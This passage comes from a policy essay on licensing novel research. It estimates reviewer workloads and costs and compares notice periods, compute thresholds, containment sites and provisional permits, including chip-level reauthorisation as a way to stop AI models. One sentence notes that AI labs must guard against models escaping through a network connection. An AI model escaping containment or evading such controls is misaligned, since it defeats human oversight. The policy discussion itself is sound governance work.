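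The authority could create some comparisons of its own. Suppose it refused 50,000 harmless projects a year but let a random 1,000 of those it considered least worrying go ahead under close supervision. After a few years it would have a fair idea of how valuable the refused work was. It would learn little about catastrophic danger, because at a rate of 1 in 16,700, as in the earlier example of review, a sample that small would probably contain no dangerous projects. An enforcer with no mandate beyond preventing disaster would have little reason to run such a trial, so its founding treaty would have to require one.

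### Twelve thousand reviewers

Suppose that researchers propose 1 million novel projects a year and that a proper review takes 20 hours. Reviewing them all would take 20 million hours. A full-time reviewer who spends 1,650 hours a year on applications can complete about 82, so the authority would need roughly 12,000 reviewers, or about 24,000 if two people had to read each application.

Employing 12,000 reviewers at $150,000 each, including overheads, would cost $1.8 billion a year, a very small fraction of what the world spends on research. Finding them would be harder, because anyone qualified to judge unprecedented work is probably also qualified to do such work. Applicants would spend more time than the reviewers. If each application took 100 hours to prepare, a little less than each site needed in the study of American review boards, preparing them all would take the full-time work of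 about 60,000 researchers.

The silence rule determines what happens to applications that the authority has too few reviewers to read. An authority with 10 per cent fewer reviewers than it needs leaves 100,000 applications unread each year. If silence means refusal, half a million projects will be waiting after five years, and a new applicant will wait almost seven months. If silence means consent, the 100,000 projects go ahead without review. If 10 in every million projects are dangerous and reviewers catch 30 per cent of those, review would have stopped an average of only 0.3 dangerous projects a year among the 100,000.

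Narrowing the novelty trigger saves far more work than any change in procedure. If the trigger selected 1,000 projects a year, only 12 reviewers would be needed. The smaller workload is a large part of the appeal of regulating AI by computation, although a limit as low as 10^22 would cover many more projects than the handful of frontier models under national licences.

### Designs between the extremes

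**Notice with a deadline** would mainly reduce false refusals caused by delay. Every researcher with a novel project would file a short description and could start after, say, 30 days unless the authority objected. About 420 reviewers could spend half an hour on each of the million notices and 20 hours on the most worrying 1 per cent. If the quick reading picked out half of the dangerous projects, the full reviews would stop 1.5 of the 10 dangerous projects and about 500 harmless ones. If reviewers fully reviewed every project, they would stop 3 dangerous projects and 50,000 harmless ones. The authority would also learn what people were working on, but a dangerous project would go ahead whenever officials missed the warning or the deadline.

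Approval by scale protects small projects from false refusal and lets reviewers concentrate on large ones. Aguirre combines it with an assessment of what a model can do. Under this proposal, developers could train an AI system without permission if it were strong in no more than one of autonomy, generality and intelligence. They would have to register a system strong in two. For one strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve their safety plan in advance. Training above 10^27 operations would be illegal until countries agreed to lift the cap. An international agency could lower the cap as methods improved, or raise it if it judged this safe.

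Aguirre's cap is 1,000 times higher than the upper limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which shows how little agreement there is about where danger begins. The categories of strength also require developers to predict a model's abilities before they train it. Scale would be a poor trigger for anything that copies itself, such as the polymer.

With **licensed containment sites**, the authority would inspect buildings instead of reviewing each proposed experiment. Scientists could try any experiment inside an approved site, but would need permission to take the product out. This would reduce false refusals of work whose results nobody can predict, and could also reduce false approvals. For example, reviewers who catch 30 per cent of dangerous projects let 7 out of 10 proceed. If all 10 took place in sites where containment failed for one project in 100, an average of 0.1 would escape.

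The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar provision for Schedule 1 chemicals. Each country may make them for research, medicine or protection against chemical attack at a "single small-scale facility", with limits on the size of its equipment. Laboratories may also make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine without declaring it.

Containment only postpones the decision about release, and people may still get it wrong, as they did with CFCs. It also cannot stop a scientist from taking a dangerous idea home. An AI laboratory needs protection against thieves and against models that escape through a network connection. If there were too few sites, long waits for a place could amount to refusal.

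A **provisional permit** would reduce false approvals by letting reviewers reconsider as evidence arrived. The chemist might be allowed to make a milligram of the polymer over one month, with further permission depending on the results. If half of the dangerous projects that reviewers had missed showed a recognisable warning sign at this stage, and the stage itself did no damage, the authority would stop 6.5 out of 10 dangerous projects instead of 3. Aguirre describes a version for AI in which chips run only a set amount of computation before they need a new authorisation. An authority could then stop a model by withholding that authorisation, without having to find the data centre or win a court case.

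The extra checks, at four renewals of five hours each, would double the authority's workload, and it would need about 24,000 reviewers in total. Harmless work would also have to stop if its permit expired before officials renewed it. Renewing permits automatically unless someone objected would avoid that, but work could then continue despite a warning sign in a report that nobody had read.
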